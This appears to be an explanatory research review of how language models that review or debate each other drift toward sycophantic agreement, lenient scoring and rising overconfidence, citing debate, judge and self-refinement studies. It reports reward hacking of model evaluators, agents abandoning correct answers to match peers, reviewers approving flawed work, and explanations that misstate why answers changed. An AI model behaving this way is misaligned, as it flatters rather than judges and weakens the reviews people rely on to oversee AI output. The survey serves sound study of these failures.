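# Escalating praise and confidence among language models that review each other's work

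## How models review each other, and what would count as escalation

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Developers often use one model to check another's work. For example, if a company wants a report on battery prices, one copy of a model writes a draft and a second copy lists its faults. The first copy then revises the draft and the second reviews it again, until the reviewer approves. A review pipeline is a system that passes one model's output to another model, or to another copy of the same model, for criticism, scoring or approval.

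Microsoft added a simple form of model review to its office software in March 2026. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, by the Microsoft employee gauravanand (2026), describes Critique, a mode of the Copilot research agent. One model drafts a report, and a second checks and improves it once before the user receives it. The models come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The grader in Microsoft's test of the design was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored reports on 100 research tasks against written rubrics. Reports produced with a reviewer scored 3.3 points higher on breadth and depth of analysis and 2.6 points higher on factual accuracy than those produced without one.

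Having models review each other's work may well be sound, but it fails if they become more generous and more confident with each exchange while the work stays the same. We can't tell from a pipeline's own records whether this is happening, because a score can rise when the work improves, when the reviewer becomes more lenient, or both.

### Four arrangements

A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Two instances may share the same weights, the learned numbers that define a model, and still behave differently because their contexts differ.

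The battery report uses the writer-and-reviewer arrangement. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short sample program for developers, runs this arrangement in a loop until the reviewer returns the word "PASS", with no limit on the number of rounds. The reviewer is given its instructions, the task and the current draft, but none of its earlier verdicts. The writer is given all its past attempts and the latest feedback. Microsoft's *Reflection*, a comparable sample built on the company's AutoGen toolkit, includes the previous review in the reviewer's context and prompts it to check whether the coder has addressed it. The coder receives each review as a user message, the type that normally contains what a person has typed.

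Microsoft publishes the log of one run in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was both coder and reviewer. The task was to write a function that sums the even numbers in a list. The reviewer's first verdict was to revise the code, with a request for a check on the input. The coder's next attempt opened with appreciation for the feedback and added the check. The reviewer then approved it on the basis that the coder had addressed the earlier comments. But the new function rejects tuples, a Python type similar to lists, which the old one would have handled, so a programmer might reasonably prefer the first version.

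In self-refinement, one model criticises and rewrites its own output. In the simplest version, everything happens in a single context, so the model criticises a draft presented as its own and can still read its comments on earlier drafts. Other versions separate the roles. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, discussed below, uses a generator that writes essays and an evaluator that returns comments and a score.

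In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, distinguish debates with and without a judge. In debates without a judge, the debaters have equal standing and a majority vote typically settles the result. A judge is a further instance that reads the debaters' responses and decides. The paper also defines a failure called disagreement collapse, in which a debate that began with at least one correct answer and at least one dissenter does not end in correct agreement. The collapse rate is the share of debates with that starting point that fail this way. Debates without a judge count as collapsed even if they end still divided, so a high rate does not by itself mean that the debaters gave in to each other.

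In a relay chain, each instance receives a text, rewrites or summarises it, and passes it on without any reviewer. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps in *Lost Before Translation*. Each step was a fresh call to Gemini 3.0 Flash, given only the previous message and a fixed instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. Any accumulated change therefore had to be in the text itself.

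Agents may also talk with no draft to approve, as the AI shopkeeper Claudius and the AI manager Seymour Cash did in an Anthropic trial.

### Praise, agreement and confidence

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising someone beyond what the evidence supports. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. Forty-four of the papers covered models that openly give way to a user's factual or logical error, while only 12 covered open praise of a user's abilities, character or work. Results depend on which behaviour is tested. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark built on factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one built on personal advice.

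A single reply can also contain praise without agreement, or the reverse. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model echoes a false claim, and records praise separately, whether or not the claim is true. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures excess praise, which is the praise in a reply minus the amount the contribution deserves given its quality and the user's expected ability, with a floor at zero. By this measure, 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% of replies from GPT-5.4 over-praised the user. For Sonnet, the share ranged from 0.3% on chemistry questions to 42% on moral reasoning. These rates come from single replies to simulated human users, so they don't show whether praise grows over repeated exchanges.

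For a reviewer, the corresponding level is leniency, a tendency to score work above its independently measured quality, whether or not this grows. Inflation measures leniency as the reviewer's score minus an independent score of the same work, and is negative if the reviewer is too harsh. The reviewer in most experiments is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. Its leniency may depend on who wrote the work. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. Using a separate evaluator does not necessarily remove leniency. Anthropic built a writer-and-evaluator system for whole applications and found that the separate evaluator was still inclined to be generous towards model-written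 work.

Escalation adds time. It is inflation, praise or confidence that rises over rounds without a matching rise in quality.

Agreement means that instances give the same answer or verdict, right or wrong. Confidence is how sure a model's output sounds, whether through a stated percentage or through wording, such as "is" instead of "may". Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

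Escalation, agreement, confidence and calibration do not imply one another. Two debaters can settle on the same answer at 60% confidence each, or finish 95% sure of opposite answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that when a user objected and named an alternative, most assistant models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Three instances that agree at 90% confidence are well calibrated if such answers are right nine times in ten and badly calibrated if half are wrong, though the transcripts may look the same in both cases. A model that states 95% confidence in every round and is right 70% of the time is overconfident from the start but does not escalate. Confidence can also climb when a model has no one to agree with and receives no praise. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly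 paraphrased their own output, and on one set of texts the inflation of stated certainty was still rising after five calls.

### A worked example and a test

Suppose a reviewer scores three successive drafts out of 10, and an independent measure puts a number on the quality of each.

| Independent quality | Reviewer's scores | Inflation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | Constant leniency |
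| 6, 6, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | Escalation |
| 6, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 1 | Better work, constant leniency |

The reviewer's scores alone could rise from 7 to 8 to 9 whether or not the work improved. Inflation can also grow while the scores stay the same. If the reviewer gave 8 each time while quality fell from 7 to 5, inflation would grow from 1 to 3.

The share of drafts that have been approved can rise with every round even if the reviewer's standard stays the same. If a reviewer has the same one-in-five chance of wrongly passing a flawed draft in each round, independently of earlier rounds, a loop that runs until it gets a pass will accept flawed work within five rounds about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

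A test for escalation needs several rounds, an independent measure of quality, and a comparison in which the reviewer cannot see earlier praise. The measure could be an answer key, a suite of software tests, or human graders. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used human graders, who scored the essays by the same criteria as the model evaluator. This rules out different criteria as an explanation for any gap between the human and model scores.

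Comparison with a blinded reviewer shows where the inflation comes from. If the third draft has a quality of 6, for example, the reviewer might give it 9. If a fresh reviewer that sees only the draft gives it 7, the earlier exchange has added two points. If the fresh reviewer also gives it 9, the text has become more pleasing to reviewers without getting better, and hiding the history will not help. In Anthropic's sample loop, the reviewer never sees its old verdicts, so only the second kind of inflation can occur, while both kinds can occur in Microsoft's.

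In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six judges rated answers from agents that had read their peers' views. They rated each answer twice, once alone and once with the peers' views visible. The same answer got different ratings, and seeing the discussion made the peers' effect look larger to some judges and smaller to others, which an average over judges could hide. The study also gives a reason to distrust a model as the independent measure. When judges had the correct answer for comparison, they gave high ratings to 97.5% of the answers known to be correct. Without it, they did so for only 73.3%.

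Earlier scores can sway a judge too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models, most of them from 2025 or before, score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly drawn prior score. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. However, every prior score was below the pass mark, so the experiment does not show whether a high prior score would raise the next one.

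### Why researchers expect models to be agreeable

The usual explanation starts with training on human approval. People mark which of two replies they prefer. Developers train a preference model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people like to hear that they are right, the assistant can learn to tell them they are right.

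The best-known evidence for this account comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Feedback on the same text became more positive when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The researchers also analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though people also favoured truthful replies. The preference model behind Claude 2 rated a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It favoured the sycophantic reply less often when the correction explained the mistake, and did so almost half the time only for the hardest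 misconceptions.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that light RLHF training pressure increases a language model's agreement with false beliefs if, among the replies it already produces, those that agree earn higher reward on average than those that correct. Preference data may not favor agreement everywhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds pressure to agree in some parts of the data, but the largest preferences for validating replies often occur where agreement is appropriate.

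Sharma and colleagues noticed that sycophancy was present before the reinforcement stage began, and recent work supports this observation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues trace two behaviours to different stages. Models that have only learned to predict text already lean towards a claim in the prompt, and lean further when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models rarely drop a stated answer because the user objects, but the behaviour appears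 in every model that has had further training. On this evidence, human approval contributes to agreeableness but is probably not its main source, at least in open models of up to about eight billion parameters.

These experiments all pair a model with a user. In Microsoft's sample loop, the coder and the reviewer each receive the other's work as a user message, so habits learned from interacting with people could carry over to exchanges between models.

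## Debate experiments: do models give up correct answers to agree?

Debates about questions with an answer key are useful for studying whether models yield to each other, because researchers can see when an agent abandons a correct answer. These experiments measure agreement, not praise. The agents mostly answer multiple-choice questions or short maths problems, and even the judges pick an answer rather than mark a piece of work, so the results can't show leniency or inflation directly. The experiments still matter for review pipelines because a reviewer that drops a correct objection whenever the writer disagrees will approve flawed work.

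### The disagreement collapse rate

Yao and colleagues introduced the idea of disagreement collapse in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job in the debate. A debater is supposed to defend an accurate position, so a sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to match a wrong one. A sycophantic judge repeats a confident or polished answer without assessing it independently.

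The paper sorts the state of a debate into four types. In positive agreement (PA), every agent has the correct answer, and in negative agreement (NA), they all share a wrong one. In positive disagreement (PD), the agents differ and at least one is correct. In negative disagreement (ND), they differ and all are wrong. The disagreement collapse rate is then

DCR = |PD₀ ∩ (NA_final ∪ ND_final ∪ PD_final)| ÷ |PD₀|

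where PD₀ is the set of debates that begin in positive disagreement. Suppose 100 debates begin this way, and 40 end in correct agreement, 35 in wrong agreement and 25 still divided. The rate is 60%, although only 35 debates ended in agreement on an error. With a judge, no debate can end divided, so the rate is how often the judge picks a wrong answer.

The debaters were copies of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, with Qwen's extended reasoning mode off. They debated for five rounds on 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and on the validation set of CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. After the opening round, each debater received the others' latest answers "as additional advice" and answered again in up to 100 words. In the judged debates in the table below, the judge was Qwen3-32B.

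| Debaters | MMLU Pro, no judge | MMLU Pro, judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 63% | 46% | 82% | 41% |
| Two Llama | 62% | 37% | 86% | 41% |
| Qwen and Llama | 55% | 42% | 80% | 36% |
| Three Qwen | 32% | 36% | 43% | 50% |
| Three Llama | 37% | 31% | 49% | 39% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 27% | 37% | 43% | 59% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 33% | 51% | 52% | 50% |

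Two debaters without a judge had the highest collapse rates, from 55% to 86%. Choosing between their opening answers by coin toss would fail 50% of the time, though a coin toss always produces an answer and debaters can end in disagreement. Adding a judge lowered the two-agent rates to between 36% and 46%, only modestly better than the coin toss.

Adding a judge to three debaters raised the collapse rate in five of eight cases, but accuracy over all questions rose in all eight. The collapse rate is therefore risky to use as a measure of accuracy or to compare between debates with and without a judge. It also covers only debates in which the agents initially disagree. In two-agent debates on MMLU Pro, about 10% of instances began with only one agent correct and did not end with both agreeing on the correct answer.

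To see whether sycophancy explained the failures, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the CommonsenseQA settings, debaters' scores correlated at 0.902 with how often they abandoned correct answers during disagreements, and judges' scores correlated at 0.639 with their collapse rates. The debaters' correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because Yao and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so an agent that often switches will tend to score high on both measures.

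The sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and rose in later ones, and the paper recommends capping debates at two or three rounds. This rise is the closest the study comes to showing escalation, but the scores, which another model assigned, measure copying rather than praise or confidence.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

The persona trial changed the agents' instructions, which gives better evidence about cause. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts for debaters. They told the level 1 agent, the "troublemaker", to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing. They told the level 8 agent, the "peacemaker", that its main goal was to please the other agents, even at the expense of accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, they tested 45 persona combinations for each pair of identical models and 81 for Qwen with Llama, counting no persona as an option.

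Two copies of Qwen had their lowest accuracy, 81.98%, when both had the peacemaker persona. Their best combination of personas reached 83.87%, only slightly above the 83.62% they scored with no persona. When Qwen was paired with Llama, accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06% across persona combinations, compared with 81.00% with no persona. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for Llama and Qwen on MMLU Pro.

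Mixed roles often did best. In three-agent debates on CommonsenseQA, the top combination put a peacemaker with troublemakers. The Qwen–Llama pair, however, did best with two troublemakers. Some of the gains may be luck, because they are small and the researchers picked the best of dozens of combinations after seeing the results. Even the best pair on CommonsenseQA did worse than Qwen alone, which scored 85.50%.

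The judge's persona hardly mattered, whether the judge was Qwen or Llama. In two of the CommonsenseQA line-ups, accuracy stayed at around 86% to 87% across the eight levels. This is somewhat reassuring, but these judges chose between lettered options, which leaves less room to be generous than marking an essay does.

The trial shows that telling models to be sycophantic makes debates worse. It is weaker evidence that sycophancy hurts the performance of ordinary debaters, because if it did, we would expect the troublemaker prompt to help more. Perhaps a prompt can strengthen a trained habit more easily than remove it.

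### Flips from correct to incorrect

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) set up debates between models of different ability. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all from before 2025 and weak by today's standards. Groups of three debated for two rounds and then voted. The researchers compared that vote with a vote on their opening answers.

All ten groups became less accurate on CommonsenseQA, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. The largest loss was on MMLU, an older and easier test than MMLU Pro, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, six of the ten groups improved, by up to 4.4 points.

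Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. They chart these changes by group and task but don't give an overall rate. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it, and less likely as more peers did. Agents that resisted changing their answers in the first round were more likely to give in during the second.

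Political science studies have found that survey respondents show less partisan bias on factual questions when they earn money for correct answers. The researchers tried a similar incentive, telling each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce the harmful flips, and in many cases they became more common.

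A likely reason is that the prompt gives agents a motive to answer correctly but no information about which answer is correct. Money helps when a partisan respondent knows the right answer but prefers not to give it, whereas an agent that doesn't know the right answer can't act on an instruction to prefer it. The payoff sentence also doesn't help an agent decide whom to believe, unlike the rankings of peers' sycophancy that other researchers have tried. If two peers agree on a different answer, joining them may even be the agent's best way to maximise its payoff. The result therefore counts somewhat against the idea that models know the correct answer and suppress it to be agreeable. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures.

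### Updating or deference?

An agent might change its answer because a peer's answer or argument is good evidence, which is rational updating, or because a peer disagrees, regardless of the evidence, which is deference. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar distinction using terms from social psychology. Informational influence is when someone yields because they are uncertain and think the other party knows better, and normative influence is when they yield to keep the peace.

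Even a rational agent would sometimes abandon a correct answer. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. One says yes and the other two say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds of yes are now (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7)² = 3/7, a probability of 30%. The lone agent should switch, and in three such cases out of ten it will switch from right to wrong. So we can't infer deference from the number of switches from right to wrong, or from the fact that outnumbered agents switch most.

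The calculation changes if the peers' errors are not independent. If the two peers always make the same mistakes, their answers count as only one vote, and the odds are even. An agent that counts each copy of one model as a separate vote will therefore give up its own answer too easily.

Agents also change their answers without peer influence. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer MMLU-Pro questions. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: with no peer answers, with peers' answers alone, and with peers' answers and reasoning. With no peer answers, 37% of answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same in that condition, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw peers' answers alone. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, slightly more than the 295 that introduced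 one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how many peers were right. When Hao and colleagues constructed the peer answers themselves, GPT-4o's accuracy was 14% when one of the four peers was correct and 89% when three were.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the peers' messages to three small open models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's reasoning accounted for 69% of the message's influence and the bare answer for the rest. Describing the peer's track record moved all three models more than giving the peer the title of professor. This looks more like updating than deference, since good reasons and a good track record are evidence that an answer is correct.

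The agents often settled on a new answer before writing out any reasoning. Batra and colleagues stopped them just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answers, this forced answer already matched the final one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. An agent's written explanation may therefore not reliably show why it changed its answer.

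Models that respond to reasons can also be persuaded by bad ones. Hao and colleagues gave models a wrong answer from a peer, with or without a plausible but false argument for it. Adding the argument raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer from 64% to 87% for GPT-4o, from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates are not typical of ordinary debates, because the researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o was susceptible. But they suggest that a model can be swayed by an argument because it fails to detect the flaw, which is different from both politeness and sound updating.

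*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked inside models for signs of an agent's original view. Each question required an unstated intermediate step. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model needs to identify Spain. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. With three peers, between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model. In three of the four models, agents that gave in still had a clear internal trace of the original intermediate step, such as Spain, as they stated the peers' answer.

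This might be deference, with the agent changing its stated answer but not its belief. But Ni and Zou call the trace a premise rather than a belief, since a model can work out "Spain" from the question alone. They also found that hiding an agent's own earlier answer from its context raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%. Activation patching, which alters a model's internal states, can test more directly what causes agents to give in.

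### When debate raises accuracy

Debate can work well when an argument exposes a specific mistake. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2025) paired Qwen3-32B with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,112 questions about cause and effect. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In one question, talent and effort each affect admission to elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The models had to decide whether talent affects how hard these students work.

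In round 1, Qwen3 correctly answered no, because nothing in the stated causes leads from talent to effort. In round 2, DeepSeek answered yes, arguing that the correlation was substantial. In round 3, Qwen3 pointed out that selection had created the correlation. Less talented students need more effort to get in, so among those admitted, low talent tends to go with high effort. In round 4, DeepSeek accepted the point and changed its answer to no.

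Qwen3's argument identifies an error and DeepSeek's new answer follows from it, so as far as a transcript can show, the argument persuaded DeepSeek. The accuracy figures would have been the same if Qwen3 had merely repeated "no" and DeepSeek had given way.

Over the whole set, debate raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5% and Qwen3's from 84.2% to 89.4%. DeepSeek could have gained by copying a stronger partner, but indiscriminate copying would have lowered Qwen3's accuracy. The main weakness is that neither model had a second attempt without a partner. In the GPT-4o experiment, individual accuracy on disputed questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% when they read their peers' reasoning. After a majority vote over all questions, both methods gave 77.35% accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also compares debate with isolated self-correction.

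Voting may account for much of the apparent benefit of debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on seven benchmarks. One copy alone averaged 72.1%, and a vote among five independent answers averaged 76.9%. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the average was 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five.

Their theoretical explanation treats each agent as keeping a tally for every possible answer. The agent picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its tally, then adds one to an answer's tally each time it reads that answer from another agent. Suppose an agent has a tally of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents that are also right 60% of the time. On average, this adds 3 to the correct tally and 2 to the wrong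 one, making them 6 and 4, so the agent is still right 60% of the time.

Individual debates drift towards the right or wrong answer, but expected accuracy stays the same. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale. Some groups in this model abandon correct answers even though none of the agents are sycophantic.

For debate to improve on this, agents must be drawn more strongly to correct answers than to wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises in the same mathematical model if agents give more weight to more confident answers, provided that those answers are more likely to be correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale account with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions. Choi and colleagues artificially favored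 correct answers by fixing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. The method requires the answer key, so it isn't practical, but it shows how much accuracy debates lose when agents abandon correct answers.

### Collapses, corrections and newer models

Counting only collapses can make debate seem worse than it is, because debate also corrects wrong answers. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) analysed 6,925 MMLU-Pro debates, each among three copies of one model. They define collapse more narrowly, as a correct opening majority becoming a wrong final majority. The 6,525 debates among open models produced 251 collapses and 804 corrections. Keeping every opening majority would have prevented all the collapses but lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. A small net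 change in accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. In 200 debates among copies of GLM-4.6, six majorities went from correct to wrong and five from wrong to correct, so accuracy fell by only half a point.

Some newer models collapse less often. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.2%, although the two revised their answers about equally often. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each had one collapse in 200 debates. Open reasoning models also collapse; Li and colleagues found both collapses and corrections in all eleven of their tests of these models.

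Even when debate slightly improves accuracy, the agreement it produces can be misleading. Batra and colleagues compared debate with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. They also estimated how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to, using 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. After twelve rounds on questions that began in dispute, three debaters were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone. If reviewers in a pipeline discuss a draft before approving it, three approvals may provide little more evidence than one.

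Models can also express agreement without changing their position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested committees of GPT-5.6 models, some of which also included open models, on political and social questions that have no correct answer. Under friendly instructions, members reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet in at least 92% of comparisons, a member's final choice was the same as its first. The amount of agreement in a transcript may therefore reflect the tone set by the prompt more than any change of view.

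## Debate experiments: does confidence rise as models argue?

An agent can become more confident in its answer during a debate without changing it, so researchers need to measure confidence separately from answers. In the best-known study, the two sides can't agree because each has to defend an assigned position.

### Betting on victory

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged formal policy debates among ten models available in early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each debate, one model argued for a motion and another argued against it. The six motions were adapted from school debating championship topics. One would cap an individual's voting rights in a large social media platform at 15%.

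Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 that it would win and explained the bet in private notes. The opening speeches were simultaneous, so both models placed their first bets before reading an opposing argument. For later bets, a model could read all the speeches from earlier rounds and its own latest speech, but not its opponent's latest speech.

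Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable.

| Condition | Bet after opening | Bet after rebuttal | Bet after final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
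| Identical copies, told the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so if both sides are well calibrated, their bets on themselves will average 50 overall. For example, if the side proposing the motion wins 30% of the time, its bets should average 30 and the opposing side's 70. An average above 50 therefore shows that the debaters are overconfident, even if we don't know who won. In debates between different models, the average bet was 22.9 points too high after the opening speeches and 33.3 points too high at the end.

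This test is useful because the available judges were unreliable. Prasad and Nguyen had a panel of six models judge the debates between different models. The judges were unanimous in only 38% of debates, and the side opposing the motion won 72%.

The argument is weaker for a single debate. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75% chance of winning. Their actual chances can't both be that high, but two debaters with different information can each have good reason to expect victory, like poker players who both hold strong hands. In these experiments, each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. But calibrated debaters would also sometimes both expect to lose, and in the debates between different models, both sides finished with confidence above 50% every time.

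The rise in bets is a clear case of escalation. Neither side could switch positions, so the average chance of winning stayed at 50%, and nothing could justify a higher average bet in later rounds.

This growing confidence differs from mutual praise because each model became surer of its own case against an opponent. Only one side could win, so each model was also rating its opponent's chances lower. A reviewer that behaved this way would become surer of its verdict with each exchange, whether it approved or rejected the work. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect reviewers to become more generous.

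It's also unclear how much of the rise came from arguing with an opponent. The speech templates required models to explain "Why We Win" and, in the final speech, why any losses did not undermine their case, so each model placed its later bets just after arguing that it was winning. Models might have become just as confident by writing three such speeches alone, but none of the conditions tested this. In a further trial between identical copies, Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider both why they would win and why the opponent could. The average bet rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%, so the instructions seem to matter a great deal.

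The changes in confidence also varied by model. In debates between different models, Gemma 3 27B's average bet rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell slightly, from 65.4% to 64.0%. When models knew the odds were even, about half of the average rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, whose opening bets were well below 50%. In the same condition, o3-mini and QwQ-32B started and finished at about 50%.

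### Confidence when debaters can change their minds

In most multi-agent debates, the agents' task is to find the right answer, and they can abandon their own, so a rise in average confidence doesn't prove overconfidence. If debate improves accuracy from 80% to 90%, confidence should rise by the same amount. We need an answer key to tell whether confidence has risen too far.

In CRAwDAD, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model debated questions about cause and effect that had an answer key. Vamosi and Forkert asked both models to state their confidence, which rose sharply once the models agreed. When the second model immediately accepted the first one's answer, it was very confident in that answer even if the first model had not been. When a model changed its mind, it often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. A model that defended its answer was at least as confident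 after the criticism as before.

Some of this extra confidence was justified, because debate made both models more accurate. In 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. A system that consulted the second model only when the first speaker's confidence was low would have missed these errors. Vamosi and Forkert estimate that this approach would have lowered accuracy by 5.7%.

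However, only 148 of the 10,112 debates ended without consensus, and at least 10.6% of final answers were incorrect. More than 900 debates must therefore have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer.

The confidence levels may not be typical. Vamosi and Forkert told the first speaker to be confident, because in early trials the models had doubted their answers and taken much longer to respond. Neither model stated a confidence below 60%, and they were about as confident in their wrong opening answers as in their right ones. The models were also more likely to concede to a more confident opponent. Vamosi and Forkert could not tell whether the confident critiques were better or the models were reacting to the stated number, in which case a confident error would spread as easily as a confident correction.

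### When agreement should raise confidence

Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right (64/68). An agent that learns the other gave the same answer should therefore raise its confidence from 80% to 94%.

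On the other 32% of questions, the agents disagree, and each should lower its confidence in its own answer to 50%. Across all questions, each agent's average confidence in its own answer is still 80% (0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50%). In general, new evidence can raise or lower a calibrated agent's confidence in a particular claim, but the agent can't expect a rise on average, because if it did, it should already have been more confident.

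If the agents make exactly the same errors, perhaps because they are copies of one model with the same misconceptions, they always agree. They are still right only 80% of the time, so agreement should not raise their confidence. If their errors are identical on half the questions and independent on the other half, an agreed answer is right about 86% of the time (0.72 ÷ 0.84).

Agents that start out independent can stop being independent once they discuss their answers. If one agent simply adopts the other's answer, the answer is still right only 80% of the time. But an argument that the agent can check can justify more confidence. When Qwen3 pointed out that selection had created the correlation between talent and effort, DeepSeek had a reason to be more confident in the new answer, regardless of how many agents held it.

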